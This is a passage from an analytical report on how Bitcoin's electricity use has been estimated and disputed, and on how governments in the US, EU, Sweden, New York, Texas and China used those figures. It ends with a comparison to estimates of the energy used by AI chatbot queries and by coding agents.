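The Cambridge index had a milder form of the same fault. Until August 2023, its best-guess estimate assumed that every profitable machine model less than five years old supplied an equal share of the network's computing power. Older machines are less powerful, so the estimate included huge numbers of them to reach that share. When bitcoin's price jumped in December 2017, Bitmain machines from 2013 and 2014 became profitable again, and the model implied that they made up most of the devices on the network.

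The error mattered most in 2021, when high profits brought many old models above the break-even point. China banned cryptocurrency mining that year, and miners elsewhere ran out of places to plug in their equipment. Some left new machines in warehouses. Neumueller, who leads the Cambridge research, reasoned that owners short of space would already have replaced their old machines with the best ones they had.

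Neumueller tested this with US import records. He took the weight of the mining equipment that entered the United States between March 2022 and March 2023 and converted it to hashrate, using the hashrate per kilogram of four recent models from Canaan, one of the three big manufacturers. The result was 56 exahashes a second, or 147 worldwide when scaled up by the American share of the network. That is close to the observed rise of 131, from 201 to 332 exahashes a second.

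The match supports the idea that new machines drove the growth, but it cannot show how many old machines stayed switched on, because import records omit equipment that never moves. The scaling also assumes that the rest of the world was buying machines at the American rate, which is doubtful because miners had recently been moving from China to the United States.

Neumueller's other evidence was Canaan's sales figures, which he compared with the two versions of the model.

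| Age of machine at the end of 2021 | Share of Canaan's hashrate sold, 2017–2021 | Old Cambridge model | Revised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 44.8% | 12.1% | 20.9% |
| Under 3 years, in total | 77.5% | 59.3% | 75.7% |
| 3 to 4 years | 17.8% | 27.0% | 18.6% |
| 4 to 5 years | about 5% | 13.5% | about 5% |

The revised model, which gives each type of machine less weight as it ages, fits Canaan's figures well for the older machines. It still gives the newest machines less than half the share they have in Canaan's figures, so the revision may not have gone far enough. Neumueller kept the revision cautious because Canaan had less than a fifth of the market and some of the machines it sold in 2021 were probably not yet running. However, the comparison also treats every machine sold since 2017 as still in use, which would make the newest machines' share look too small.

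The revision lowered the estimate for 2021 from 104.0 to 89.0 TWh, for 2022 from 105.3 to 95.5 TWh, and for 2023 up to mid-August from 75.7 to 70.4 TWh. It also lowered the estimated energy use of the average machine in 2021 from 74.2 to 63.6 J/TH, which accounts for the whole 14% cut in that year's total. Estimates for earlier years hardly changed, because mining machines were improving so quickly then that old ones soon became unprofitable and dropped out of the calculation anyway.

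JPMorgan's analysts had used the index to estimate what miners spend to produce one bitcoin. Within a week of the index's revision, they cut that figure from $21,000 to $18,000, according to The Block's *JPMorgan lowers bitcoin mining cost estimate following CBECI revision* (2023). Bitcoin was trading at about $25,800, so the apparent margin on each coin grew from $4,800 to $7,800, although miners' actual costs had not changed. The bank also reduced its estimate of how much a one-cent change in the price of a kilowatt-hour affects the cost of producing a bitcoin, from $4,300 to $3,800.

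### What miners reported

Import and sales records are indirect evidence. For the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025), Neumueller and colleagues surveyed 49 mining firms directly. The firms operated in 23 countries and together ran nearly 48% of the network's hashrate, and about two-fifths of them were listed on a stock exchange. The researchers estimated that as of June 2024 the average machine used 28.2 J/TH, 24% less than a year earlier, and that Bitcoin used about 138 TWh a year, 17% more than a year earlier.

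The published total appears to be a hardware-based estimate with better data on the machines. The firms expected 61.8 exahashes a second of equipment to be retired by the end of 2024, which the researchers gave as 11.1% of the hashrate, so the whole network ran at about 557 exahashes a second. At 28.2 J/TH, that network would draw 15.7 GW, or 137.5 TWh a year, almost exactly the published figure. This calculation adds nothing for cooling. Including the 10% overhead that Cambridge uses in its index would raise the total to about 151 TWh, unless the efficiency figure already includes cooling.

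The survey therefore mainly tests the assumed mix of machines. The revised index did well, projecting nearly the same average efficiency as the survey found. De Vries, Bevand and Cambridge had all assumed an electricity price of 5 cents per kWh. The median firm in the survey reported 4.5 cents for electricity alone and 5.55 cents with its other costs included.

These results apply to the firms that answered, which reported 75.4% of their activity in the United States. Cambridge's earlier mining map put the United States at 38%, China at 21% and Kazakhstan at 13% in December 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026). China was not among the survey's top five countries, although some miners there reportedly kept mining after the ban. Neumueller and colleagues acknowledge that they probably overstated the American share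 and understated Russia's. People who mine illegally also have good reason not to answer a survey. If they run older machines than the large American companies, the true total is higher than 138 TWh.

### The newest figures

In 2026 Neumueller previewed the second edition of the survey at an investors' conference. He estimated that Bitcoin was using about 190 TWh a year in December 2025, up 38% in eighteen months (The Energy Mag, *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix*, 2026). The estimate is preliminary and based largely on data from firms with a little more than half of the hashrate.

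The most recent figures for Digiconomist have no exact date. A copy of its page from November 2023 or later shows 167.55 TWh. CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency data site, compared the two indexes in an undated article and put both at about 205 TWh.

| Estimate | Period | TWh a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge index, revised | 2021 | 89.0 |
| Cambridge index, revised | 2022 | 95.5 |
| Cambridge survey | June 2024 | 138 |
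| Digiconomist | undated, November 2023 or later | 167.55 |
| Cambridge survey, preliminary | December 2025 | about 190 |
| Both indexes, according to CryptoRank | undated | about 205 |

If CryptoRank is right, two methods that once differed by 39% on average now agree. This is probably because miners now spend most of their income on electricity, which they do not do in a boom. In April 2024 the network halved the reward for each block to 3.125 bitcoins, so miners now collect about 164,000 new coins a year, worth $11.7 billion at the 5 March 2026 price of roughly $71,000. At 5 cents per kWh, 190 TWh costs $9.5 billion, or 81% of that income. Both methods still depend on the same 5-cent price.

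Bitcoin's electricity use has been rising quickly, whichever estimate is best. By Cambridge's estimates, it more than doubled between 2021 and the end of 2025. Yet *Remember when bitcoin was killing the planet?* (van Rooyen, 21 September 2026) said that Bitcoin used about 138 TWh a year and that the figure had "barely moved in years". The 138 TWh figure is from June 2024.

Neumueller used the survey to put Bitcoin's emissions at about 48 million tonnes a year in December 2025, up from 40 million in June 2024. That is still well below the 69 million tonnes that Mora and colleagues took as their starting point for 2017, when the network was a small fraction of its later size. Part of the reason is cleaner power. The surveyed firms reported that the low-carbon share of their electricity had risen from 52.4% to 59.4%, though some of that rise comes from better survey coverage of countries with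 plenty of hydropower, such as Ethiopia.

### How much of the research can outsiders check?

Lei, Masanet and Koomey reviewed Bitcoin energy models in 2021 and proposed guidelines for such work. According to Sai and Vranken, computer scientists in the Netherlands, Lei and his colleagues found that other studies shared the problems in Mora's paper, but they examined too few models to characterise the whole field. Sai and Vranken therefore searched more widely, starting with 2,863 results, including blog posts and industry white papers, and keeping 128 studies.

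| Shortcoming | Studies, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Does not discuss the reliability of outside data | 101 (79%) |
| Does not build on existing theory | 95 (74%) |
| Does not share source code | 86 (67%) |
| Does not share data | 55 (43%) |
| Has no explicit research design | 44 (34%) |

Elsewhere in the paper, Sai and Vranken put the share without code at 79%, but this looks like a slip, since 79% is their figure for unreliable outside data. The percentages probably make the field look somewhat worse than it is, because the 128 studies include literature reviews and case studies that may have had no code to share. One of the two researchers did most of the grading, and the other independently graded eight studies and agreed on seven.

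Mora and colleagues were in the minority that published both data and code, which allowed critics to find out what was wrong with their paper. Critics of Digiconomist's index had no such data and code to work from.

Open data also allowed Sai and Vranken to find a weakness in de Vries's 2020 argument that miners were still relying on old machines. In his spreadsheet, he had assumed that Bitmain sold equal numbers of each model, old and new, in the first half of 2019. Part of the old machines' large share therefore came from this assumption.

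They also criticised his 2018 paper for assuming that a mining machine lasts one to two years, because miners were still buying and using the Antminer S9 at the end of 2021. But assuming a longer life would not necessarily lower his estimate. Over four years, an S9 uses about $2,400 of electricity at 5 cents per kWh. If the machine costs $500, its production cost, electricity makes up 83% of the total cost, well above the 60% he used. If it costs about $2,000, its retail price, the share is 55%. His estimate therefore depends at least as much on the machine's assumed price as on its assumed lifetime.

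Cambridge was also criticized because its researchers published no record of the conversations behind their 5-cent power price. Most new studies since the index appeared have still used 5 cents. Sai and Vranken found that doubling the price to 10 cents would have lowered Cambridge's estimate by about 38% in July 2022. The assumption has held up for the firms in the 2025 survey, but other researchers used it for six years without being able to see the evidence.

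### Who paid for the research

The critics in this literature are a small, overlapping group. Lei, Masanet, Koomey and Vranken all signed the Masanet reply to Mora, and Vranken later wrote the larger review with Sai. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than four separate opinions would be. Coin Center funded Koomey's 2019 report with a grant, but the Masanet reply, published the same year, declared no competing interests. The reply's central claims do not depend on trusting its signatories, because Houy separately reached almost the same emissions figure and both replies were published with their data and code.

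Mora's team had no visible stake in cryptocurrency. They thanked SeaGrant Hawaii, a public research programme, for paying for their computers. The outside expert who settled disagreements over Sai and Vranken's grading came from Protocol Labs, the company behind the Filecoin cryptocurrency.

Cambridge has the widest range of backers. In 2023 the programme that runs its index listed 14 institutional partners, including the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, Britain's foreign ministry, Visa, Mastercard and Goldman Sachs. Two other partners, Fidelity and Invesco, launched bitcoin funds in 2024. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's own researchers warned in *A deep dive into Bitcoin's environmental impact* that interest groups on both sides were competing to sway the public and policymakers with selective data.

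Cambridge's results do not consistently favour the industry. The 2023 revision lowered the estimates, and Blockworks' *Why did Cambridge revise its bitcoin electricity consumption index?* reported that social media users took this as a sign that mining used less power than people had been led to believe. The surveys since then have shown steep growth. The survey is more open to industry influence than the index, because the Bitcoin Mining Council, an industry group, introduced the researchers to many of the people they needed, and firms chose whether to take part. The public hashrate limits how wrong the electricity total can be, but there is no similar public record for checking the low-carbon share. That share is the figure the industry most likes to quote, and it comes from the firms' own answers.

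## What did governments do with the Bitcoin numbers?

Between 2018 and 2026, officials from small-town mayors to China's State Council made decisions about Bitcoin mining while researchers still disagreed about how much electricity it used. Some relied on an estimate of worldwide use, some had a local figure, and some hardly needed a number. The distinction between instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use of the numbers helps sort these cases.

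### How the White House built its range

In March 2022 President Biden ordered a federal study of digital assets, including their effect on the climate. That September the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, in *Climate and Energy Implications of Crypto-Assets in the United States* (2022), estimated that all cryptocurrencies together used 120 to 240 TWh a year worldwide. It estimated the US share at 36 to 66 TWh, or 0.9% to 1.7% of US electricity.

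The figures 120 and 240 are each a sum of best guesses for a single day, 15 August 2022, not the lowest and highest plausible values, as most readers would assume. The office took its Bitcoin estimates from Cambridge and Digiconomist. For Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, which then also ran on proof of work, it used one estimate from Digiconomist and a hardware-based one by Kyle McDonald, an artist and programmer.

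| Currency | Low total, TWh a year | High total, TWh a year |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 88.6 (Cambridge) | 144.9 (Digiconomist) |
| Ethereum | 22.9 (McDonald) | 93.9 (Digiconomist) |
| Dogecoin | 3.8 (Digiconomist) | 3.8 (Digiconomist) |
| Sum | 115.3 | 242.6 |

The upper end therefore comes entirely from applying de Vries's method three times. The office's appendix also lists the lower and upper values that the estimators themselves published. The lowest entries add up to about 58 TWh and the highest to about 277 TWh, a much wider range than the one in the summary.

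For its U.S. estimate, the office multiplied the two Bitcoin figures by 38%, Cambridge's estimate of the American share of Bitcoin mining, which gives 33 to 55 TWh. The rest of the U.S. estimate implies that about 12% of Ethereum mining took place in the United States.

The emissions figure has a similar problem. The office estimated worldwide emissions at 140 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, plus or minus 30 million. The only totals for 2022 in its appendix are three Digiconomist readings: 160 million tonnes on 30 May, 160 million on 8 June and 110 million on 16 June. The margin seems to reflect how far one website's estimate moved in seventeen days, which is a poor guide to how wrong the method might be. The office also reported that Bitcoin's emissions had grown about tenfold since 2017. It took the 2017 figures from academic studies and the 2022 ones from Digiconomist, so part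 of the reported growth may come from the change of method.

The office warned against extrapolating from current conditions, because simple extrapolations had often produced unrealistic forecasts for information technology. Yet its report's summary said that mining might add another 25 GW of demand in Texas within a decade, a third of the state's existing peak. The source was a Bloomberg article from April 2022. A constant 25 GW would use 219 TWh a year, more than three times the office's highest figure for the entire country and not far below its highest for the world. Texan mines were then drawing about 2 GW. The office acknowledged that many of the projects might never be completed, but only in the body of the report.

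The office recommended that federal agencies work out environmental standards with the industry. If those failed, it said, the administration should consider executive action, and Congress might consider laws to limit or eliminate energy-intensive mining methods. No federal limit followed. The administration later asked Congress for a 30% tax on the electricity miners use, but Congress did not pass it.

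Another recommendation had more effect. The authors argued that such wide ranges showed that miners needed to report their actual consumption, and suggested that the EIA, the government's energy statistics agency, consider collecting the data.

### Ethereum leaves the total

The White House report is dated 8 September 2022. A week later, Ethereum switched from proof of work to proof of stake, in which participants deposit coins for the chance to add a block instead of competing with computing power. Without Ethereum, the White House range would have been about 92 to 149 TWh. Differences between estimates of Ethereum's electricity use accounted for more than half the width of the original range.

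Cambridge later estimated Ethereum's power demand at 0.005% of Bitcoin's, as the EIA noted. Bitcoin used about 120 TWh in 2023 by Cambridge's index, so Ethereum used roughly 0.006 TWh. Even measured from McDonald's low figure of 22.9 TWh, Ethereum's consumption fell by more than 99.9%, so estimators who had differed by a factor of four on its earlier use had no reason to disagree about the effect of the change. The worldwide saving was somewhat smaller, because some miners moved their graphics cards to other currencies.

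No regulator ordered Ethereum's switch to proof of stake. Its developers had planned the change since the network's early years, for reasons including security, economics and energy use. They advertised the electricity saving, so public criticism of mining may have encouraged them. Bitcoin's developers have no such plan. They regard proof of work as the basis of the network's security, and its miners own specialised machines that would be worthless without it.

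### Europe rejects a ban and settles for disclosure

In November 2021 the heads of two Swedish agencies, Erik Thedéen of the Financial Supervisory Authority and Björn Risinger of the Environmental Protection Agency, called for a ban on energy-intensive mining. They wrote in the Financial Supervisory Authority's *Crypto-assets are a threat to the climate transition* that miners were coming to the Nordic countries for renewable power that Sweden needed for essential services, including fossil-free steelmaking, battery factories and electric transport.

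Mining in Sweden used about 1 TWh a year, as much as 200,000 households, according to ZME Science (2021). That was less than 1% of the country's consumption, so the case against mining depended on renewable power being scarce. Thedéen and Risinger also wanted Sweden to stop new mines and to prevent companies that trade or invest in crypto-assets from claiming to be sustainable, according to PYMNTS's *Sweden Calls on Europe to Pull the Plug on Bitcoin Mining*. Sweden did not ban mining, but in July 2023 it ended a tax discount on electricity for data centres, which had also benefited miners.

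The European Parliament took up the question in March 2022, while its economic committee was finishing the Markets in Crypto-Assets law, the first EU-wide rules for digital currencies. A few days before the vote, members on the left added an amendment that would in effect have banned currencies based on proof of work. The committee rejected it on 14 March, almost entirely along party lines. *A last-minute attempt in Europe to ban Bitcoin fails in key vote* (Hetzner, 2022) gave the count as 30 to 23 with six abstentions, while other reports had 32 to 24.

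After the defeat, Eero Heinäluoma, a Finnish Social Democrat, said that one Bitcoin transaction used 1.5 million times as much energy as a Visa payment. This can be checked with data in the White House report. In 2020, Visa, Mastercard and American Express together used about 0.5 TWh for 310 billion payments, or 1.6 watt-hours each. Dividing Bitcoin's consumption by its transactions gives 850 to 2,700 kWh per transaction, which is between half a million and 1.7 million times as much, so Heinäluoma's ratio is near the top of the range. Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, cited an estimate of only several thousand times in *An overview of fintech and cryptoassets*.

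The law that the EU adopted in 2023 relies on disclosure. It contains no ban and sets no minimum standards for how currencies add blocks, although the White House office had expected such standards within two years. Anyone issuing a crypto-asset must describe the climate impact of the method used to add blocks, and exchanges and other service providers must publish the same information on their websites for each asset they handle. Bitcoin has no issuer, so in practice the duty falls on the firms that sell it. The rules have applied to service providers since 30 December 2024, and the grace period for firms already in business ended on 1 July 2026.

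EU law requires firms to state how much electricity each asset uses in a year. If an asset uses more than 500,000 kWh, an amount Bitcoin consumes in under two minutes, they must also state the share of renewable energy, the greenhouse gas emissions and the average energy per transaction. IEA analysts consider that average meaningless. Exchanges cannot meter miners' machines, so they have to publish modelled estimates, which rest on the same assumptions about equipment and power prices that de Vries, Bevand and Cambridge argued over.

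### The survey that a lawsuit stopped

The EIA published its own estimate on 1 February 2024. *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* estimated that mining probably used 0.6% to 2.3% of US electricity. The EIA multiplied Cambridge's worldwide range for 2023, 67 to 240 TWh, by a two-year-old figure for the US share of mining, 38%, to get 25 to 91 TWh. It left out the middle of the range, so journalists received only the two ends. Cambridge's best guess of 120 TWh would have given about 45 TWh, or 1.2% of US electricity.

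The analysts compared the range of 25 to 91 TWh to the electricity use of "more than three million to more than six million homes", a line that BNN Bloomberg (2024) repeated. The comparison doesn't match their own numbers. At the 10,791 kWh a year they assumed for a home, 25 TWh would supply 2.3 million homes and 91 TWh would supply 8.4 million.

Their cross-check was better. They searched company reports, the trade press and miners' replies to members of Congress, and found 137 mines. The 101 whose maximum power draw they could find totaled 10,275 MW. They assumed that mines run at 80% of capacity, based on information from only a few sites, and estimated that these 101 use about 70 TWh a year. They described this as close to the high end of their range.

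Bitcoin's network was growing quickly, so it is fairer to compare figures for the same date. At the end of January 2024 Cambridge put the worldwide network at 19.0 GW, and 38% of that is 7.2 GW. The list of mines implies 8.2 GW, which is only about 14% higher, but the EIA had no capacity figures for 36 of the mines. That suggests the true American share was above 38%, or that the 80% was too high.

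To replace such estimates with measurements, the EIA had asked the White House budget office on 24 January for emergency permission to survey miners without the usual public comment. The budget office agreed two days later. The EIA argued that a rising bitcoin price was setting off a mining boom that could exhaust local grids already strained by extreme weather, according to *Texas Bitcoin miner sues feds over energy survey* (Rowe, 2024). Members of Congress had also been asking for mandatory disclosure since 2022. The EIA made the survey compulsory under a 1974 law, with criminal fines and civil penalties for firms that did not comply. It selected 82 firms, which had to reply by 23 February and then every month until July.

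Riot Platforms, a mining company, and the Texas Blockchain Council, a trade association, sued on 22 February. They argued that the agency had invented the urgency, that meeting such a short deadline would cost too much, and that the questions would expose confidential information. Their lawyer said that Riot would welcome a proper survey after public notice and comment. Michael Gerrard, who teaches energy regulation at Columbia University, thought the haste made sense because a government considering controls would need to act before many more mines were built. Thomas Cmar of Earthjustice, an environmental law group, called the reporting burden minimal and accused the miners of using procedure to distract from their energy use.

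A federal judge in Waco, Texas, blocked the survey on 23 February, hours before the first deadline. The EIA withdrew it three days later. Under the *Notice of Agreement* (2024), which the parties filed in court on 1 March, the agency had to destroy every reply it had received or might still receive. It also promised to publish a new proposal, take comments for 60 days and pay the plaintiffs $2,199.45 in legal costs. Neither side admitted wrongdoing, and the agreement left the agency free to survey miners through the ordinary process. The judge never made a final ruling on whether the emergency survey was legal.

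The miners won this dispute over procedure. As a result, the government lost its first direct measurements of the industry, and the estimate of 0.6% to 2.3% stayed in circulation.

### Counting again in 2026

The EIA told Fortune in 2024 that it still hoped to work with mining companies to give the public a clear picture. Later that year it was planning a second survey of miners, with a notice and public comment, Utility Dive reported. The budget office would have to approve the final survey, according to Inside Climate News' *US Government Launches New Attempt to Gather Data on Electricity Usage*.

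In January 2025 President Trump revoked the Biden order that had commissioned the White House study, and in March he ordered the government to keep a reserve of bitcoin. Officials later returned to measuring computers' electricity use because of AI. In March 2026 the EIA (2026) began voluntary trials of a questionnaire in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC, where it had identified 196 companies with data centres. Kearney, a Reuters reporter, mentioned the halted crypto survey when describing the new one, which the agency's head said would proceed in phases. In a letter of 9 April, the EIA said voluntary trials were the cheapest way to learn which questions would work in a mandatory survey.

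On 27 November 2026 the agency proposed a yearly national survey of all data centres designed for at least 1 MW of computing equipment. It expects 1,400 respondents to spend about nine hours each, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). Comments are open until 26 January 2027, and the first survey would take place that year. The notice does not specify whether replies would be compulsory. According to *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, the proposal defines a data centre as a building or area for servers, storage and networking equipment, which leaves it unclear whether a warehouse full of mining machines counts.

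Two other measures may cover mines more clearly. On 1 December Congress passed an act that requires the EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, a yearly report filled in by electricity suppliers, which already meter their customers (商傳媒). The body that writes reliability rules for the North American grid has also drafted standards for AI data centres and crypto mines that draw 50 MW or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). Those rules would apply to each site based on its own load and voltage, so they would not require an agreed national total.

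### Power bills, old power stations and financial control

Local officials had less need for the disputed total because they could see how mining affected their own networks. In 2018 Plattsburgh, a small city in upstate New York, stopped new mining for 18 months after residents and businesses complained of high bills and noise. The same year New York's regulator let municipal power companies charge crypto miners more. Two counties in Washington state also introduced special terms for miners, one to recover the extra cost of supplying them and the other to address concerns about the safety and reliability of local lines.

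Economists later estimated that mining in upstate New York had added $82 a year to the average household's electricity bill and $164 to a small business's, with a net loss to local consumers and businesses of $179 million from 2016 to 2018. The White House report quoted these figures. The estimates supported Plattsburgh's decision, but the economists published them in 2021, three years after the city acted on the evidence of its own bills.

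New York's state government was reacting to mining companies that had revived old fossil-fuel plants, including one on Seneca Lake, to run their machines. The EIA could see this pattern in data that power plants already report. At five small plants in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania, generation rose sharply from 2021, and the mines used a growing share of it.

In November 2022 New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law imposing a two-year freeze on new air permits for fossil-fuel plants that supplied proof-of-work mines on site. Miners who bought power from the grid could continue and expand. The legislature would have had no reason to exempt them if it had been worried mainly about Bitcoin's total consumption. The law's supporters cited the state's climate targets. The freeze expired in November 2024.

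Texas faced much larger numbers and chose to accommodate the miners. By early 2024 mining companies had asked to connect 41 GW to its grid, more than twice Cambridge's estimate of the whole Bitcoin network's use, although the grid operator had approved planning studies for only 9 GW. Texas pays large users to switch off when power is short. In July 2022 one mining company earned $9.5 million that way, more than the value of the bitcoin it produced that month.

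Miners present this as a service to the grid. The White House replied that mining raises peak demand, which is often why the grid operator has to ask for cuts. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated that mining had raised other Texans' electricity costs by $1.8 billion a year, or 4.7%, as Rowe reported. A 2023 state law required mines above 75 MW to register with the utility regulator, but Texas did not cap the industry.

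China's ban was the most drastic decision, and officials there cited both financial risk and energy use. In March 2021 Inner Mongolia, which had missed its energy-use targets, announced that it would close its crypto mines. The national crackdown followed in May, when the State Council's financial stability committee listed Bitcoin mining and trading among the financial risks it meant to control. In September the central bank and other agencies declared cryptocurrency transactions illegal, and the planning agency issued a notice against mining that cited its energy consumption and carbon emissions.

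The order of events suggests that financial control mattered most. Energy targets were important in the provinces and later served as a supporting reason. A government that cared mainly about the worldwide total would also have had to consider where the machines would go. Many went to the United States, whose share of Bitcoin mining rose from 3.4% in January 2020 to 37.8% two years later. Chinese hydropower had supplied most of Bitcoin's renewable electricity, and the White House report linked its loss to higher emissions per kilowatt-hour.

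### Would half the figure have changed the decision?

One rough test of whether a figure drove a decision is to ask what officials would have done if the figure had been half as large. The answers below are judgements, because officials rarely record what would have changed their minds.

| Decision | Figure in play | Main use | With half the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plattsburgh's pause, 2018 | Residents' power bills | Instrumental | Perhaps no pause |
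| China's ban, 2021 | Provincial energy targets | Symbolic nationally, instrumental in Inner Mongolia | Same ban |
| Swedish call for a ban, 2021 | 1 TWh a year in Sweden | Conceptual | Weaker case |
| EU committee vote, 2022 | 1.5 million Visa payments | Symbolic | Same vote |
| White House report, 2022 | 120 to 240 TWh worldwide | Conceptual | Much the same advice |
| New York's freeze, 2022 | Output of revived power plants | Instrumental | Perhaps a narrower law |
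| EIA survey, 2024 | 0.6% to 2.3% of US electricity | Instrumental | Probably the same survey |

The governments that restricted mining did so because of local electricity bills, particular power stations or control of the financial system. The worldwide total gave them, or their allies, an extra argument. The EIA's survey came closest to a direct use of the disputed estimates, and there the width of the range mattered more than its level. If Cambridge's lower and upper bounds had been close together, the agency would have had much less reason to seek emergency powers.

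The test does miss slower effects. Without the comparisons to whole countries, the head of Sweden's financial regulator probably would not have co-signed an appeal about steel and batteries, and the EU probably would not have included kilowatt-hours in a law on financial markets.

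## Did estimates of AI's electricity use repeat the Bitcoin dispute?

In October 2023 de Vries published a commentary on AI's electricity use in the same journal that had published his estimate for Bitcoin mining. *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence* (de Vries, 2023) became the main source for AI's best-known electricity figure, the claim that each question to ChatGPT uses about 3 watt-hours (Wh), ten times as much as a web search. Three watt-hours would run a 10-watt bulb for 18 minutes.

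### Two routes to 3 watt-hours

De Vries estimated that ChatGPT used 2.9 watt-hours (Wh) per request by dividing an estimate of its daily electricity use by an estimate of its daily requests. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, had suggested that OpenAI needed 3,617 servers to run ChatGPT, each with eight Nvidia A100 chips. Those servers would use 564 megawatt-hours (MWh) a day to handle about 195 million requests.

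Nobody outside OpenAI had counted the servers. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) later listed the assumptions behind the 564 MWh figure, including the size of the model and the typical length of questions and answers. The figure also implies that each server drew 6.5 kW around the clock. De Vries used the same 6.5 kW for servers at full power when he projected the consumption of 100,000 new Nvidia machines, as IT World Canada reported.

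The comparison with web search came from a different source, the chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, who had said that an exchange with a chatbot would probably cost ten times as much money as a keyword search. De Vries took this to suggest about 3 Wh per exchange, ten times the 0.3 Wh that Google gave for a search in 2009. As in his revenue-based Bitcoin estimates, he inferred electricity use from money. The two results agreed, but neither involved measuring a chatbot's electricity use.

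The figure then appeared in official and industry reports. In early 2024 the IEA calculated that answering all 9 billion daily web searches with ChatGPT would take almost 10 TWh a year. The Electric Power Research Institute, the US power industry's research body, used the same 2.9 Wh in a report called *Powering Intelligence*. The US Commerce Department's *Request for Comments on Bolstering Data Center Growth, Resilience, and Security*, issued through NTIA, listed that report among its references. Physics Today's *Will AI's growth create an explosion of energy consumption?* printed a chart adapted from de Vries and attributed the tenfold comparison to two different analyses.

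### The figure falls by a factor of ten

In February 2025 the research group Epoch AI recalculated the energy of a typical ChatGPT query and got 0.3 Wh, lower than an earlier estimate. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* attributed the difference to better models and chips, and to the earlier estimate assuming too much text per query. Epoch also assumed that servers ran at 70% of peak power, according to PC Gamer's *New research says ChatGPT likely consumes 10 times less energy*. The 0.3 Wh figure applies to ordinary questions, while long ones could take 2.5 to 40 Wh.

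OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in June 2025 that the average query used 0.34 Wh (quoted in Willison 2025), but he did not say how OpenAI had calculated the figure. That August, Google published a median of 0.24 Wh for text prompts in its Gemini apps and described its method. Both companies benefit from low numbers, but Epoch had reached a similar result before either published.

The largest comparison, *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), collected 134 published estimates of the energy AI uses to do a task and recorded what each one counted. Five estimates for ordinary chat on large commercial systems fell between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives a broader figure that includes a share of the energy used to develop the model.

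| Estimate | Wh | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| De Vries, 2023 | 2.9 | All the servers, at full power all day, without cooling |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 0.3 | A typical ChatGPT query on newer chips |
| Altman, 2025 | 0.34 | An "average query", with no method given |
| Google, 2025, narrow count | 0.10 | Active AI chips only |
| Google, 2025, full count | 0.24 | Chips, the rest of the server, idle machines and cooling |
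| Ostrovsky, 2026 | 0.6 | A 100-word message to a free chatbot, with a share of development |

Google's two figures show how much the result depends on what is counted. In the full count, AI chips account for 58% of the energy and machines kept idle in case demand surges account for another 10%. At Google's average overhead of 1.09, cooling and power conversion account for about 8%, which leaves roughly a quarter for the servers' ordinary processors and memory. The narrow count leaves out some equipment and also samples busier machines in Google's most efficient data centres. None of the figures companies published in 2025 includes the energy used to make the hardware.

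The correction does not show that de Vries's 2023 estimate was ten times too high. Google reported that the energy of its median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025, to 0.24 Wh. That implies about 8 Wh in May 2024, well above de Vries's 3 Wh. Gemini's figures may not apply to ChatGPT, and OpenAI has published nothing for 2023 that would settle how much of the gap was error and how much was progress. But by 2025, the 3 Wh figure described obsolete equipment.

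The IEA's later estimates drew similar criticism. It had estimated that a query used 1.25 Wh on one openly available model and 2.25 Wh on another. In *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025), Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues at Microsoft argued that such tests ignored batching, in which a server answers many users at once, and so overstated energy use by a factor of 4 to 20. Their median estimate for a large, well-run service was 0.31 Wh per query.

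### Five cars

Google's researchers had corrected an outside estimate before. In 2019 Emma Strubell and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst estimated the emissions of one architecture search, in which computers test thousands of designs for an AI model. Their figure was about 284 tonnes of CO2-equivalent, roughly what five average American cars emit over their lifetimes, including fuel. Many reports described it simply as the emissions from training an AI model.

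David Patterson and colleagues at Google recalculated the figure in 2021 and got 3.2 tonnes, about 88 times less. Most of the difference arose because Strubell's team had assumed that Google tested its designs on the full-size task, when it had used a small version. This inflated the estimate about 19-fold. Strubell's team had also assumed older graphics chips in an average American data centre, while Google had used its own efficient chips and data centre, which accounted for the remaining factor of nearly five.

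Patterson's team had an interest in a low figure, but it had records that outsiders lacked. Patterson later co-wrote Google's study of Gemini prompts.

### What a median hides

Suppose a service answers 99 short questions at 0.24 Wh each and completes one long job at 150 Wh. The median is 0.24 Wh, but the mean is 1.7 Wh because the long job uses 86% of the electricity.

Jobs done by AI agents are now common. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, for example by writing code, running it and reading the result. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that coding agents process orders of magnitude more tokens (words or parts of words) than chatbots do.

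The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather estimated how much electricity eight weeks of his own use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, consumed. In The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, he reported that 1,138 typed prompts led to more than 14,000 calls to the model, which processed 3.2 billion tokens. His best guess was 170 kWh in total, or about 150 Wh per prompt, with a range of 60 to 290. His per-prompt estimate is about 600 times the figure for a chat prompt.

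Hausfather's token counts are exact because the program logs them, but he had to assume the energy per token because Anthropic does not publish it. His calculation therefore resembles a hardware-based estimate of Bitcoin's electricity use. About 96% of the tokens were text that the agent was rereading. Hausfather assumed that rereading takes 10% of the energy of reading fresh text, because Anthropic charges 10% of the price, and he tried 1% and 25% as limits. Here too, the estimate of electricity use depends on price. Three published methods gave totals between 70 and 330 kWh, but their agreement is modest support because two of them use the same 10% assumption.

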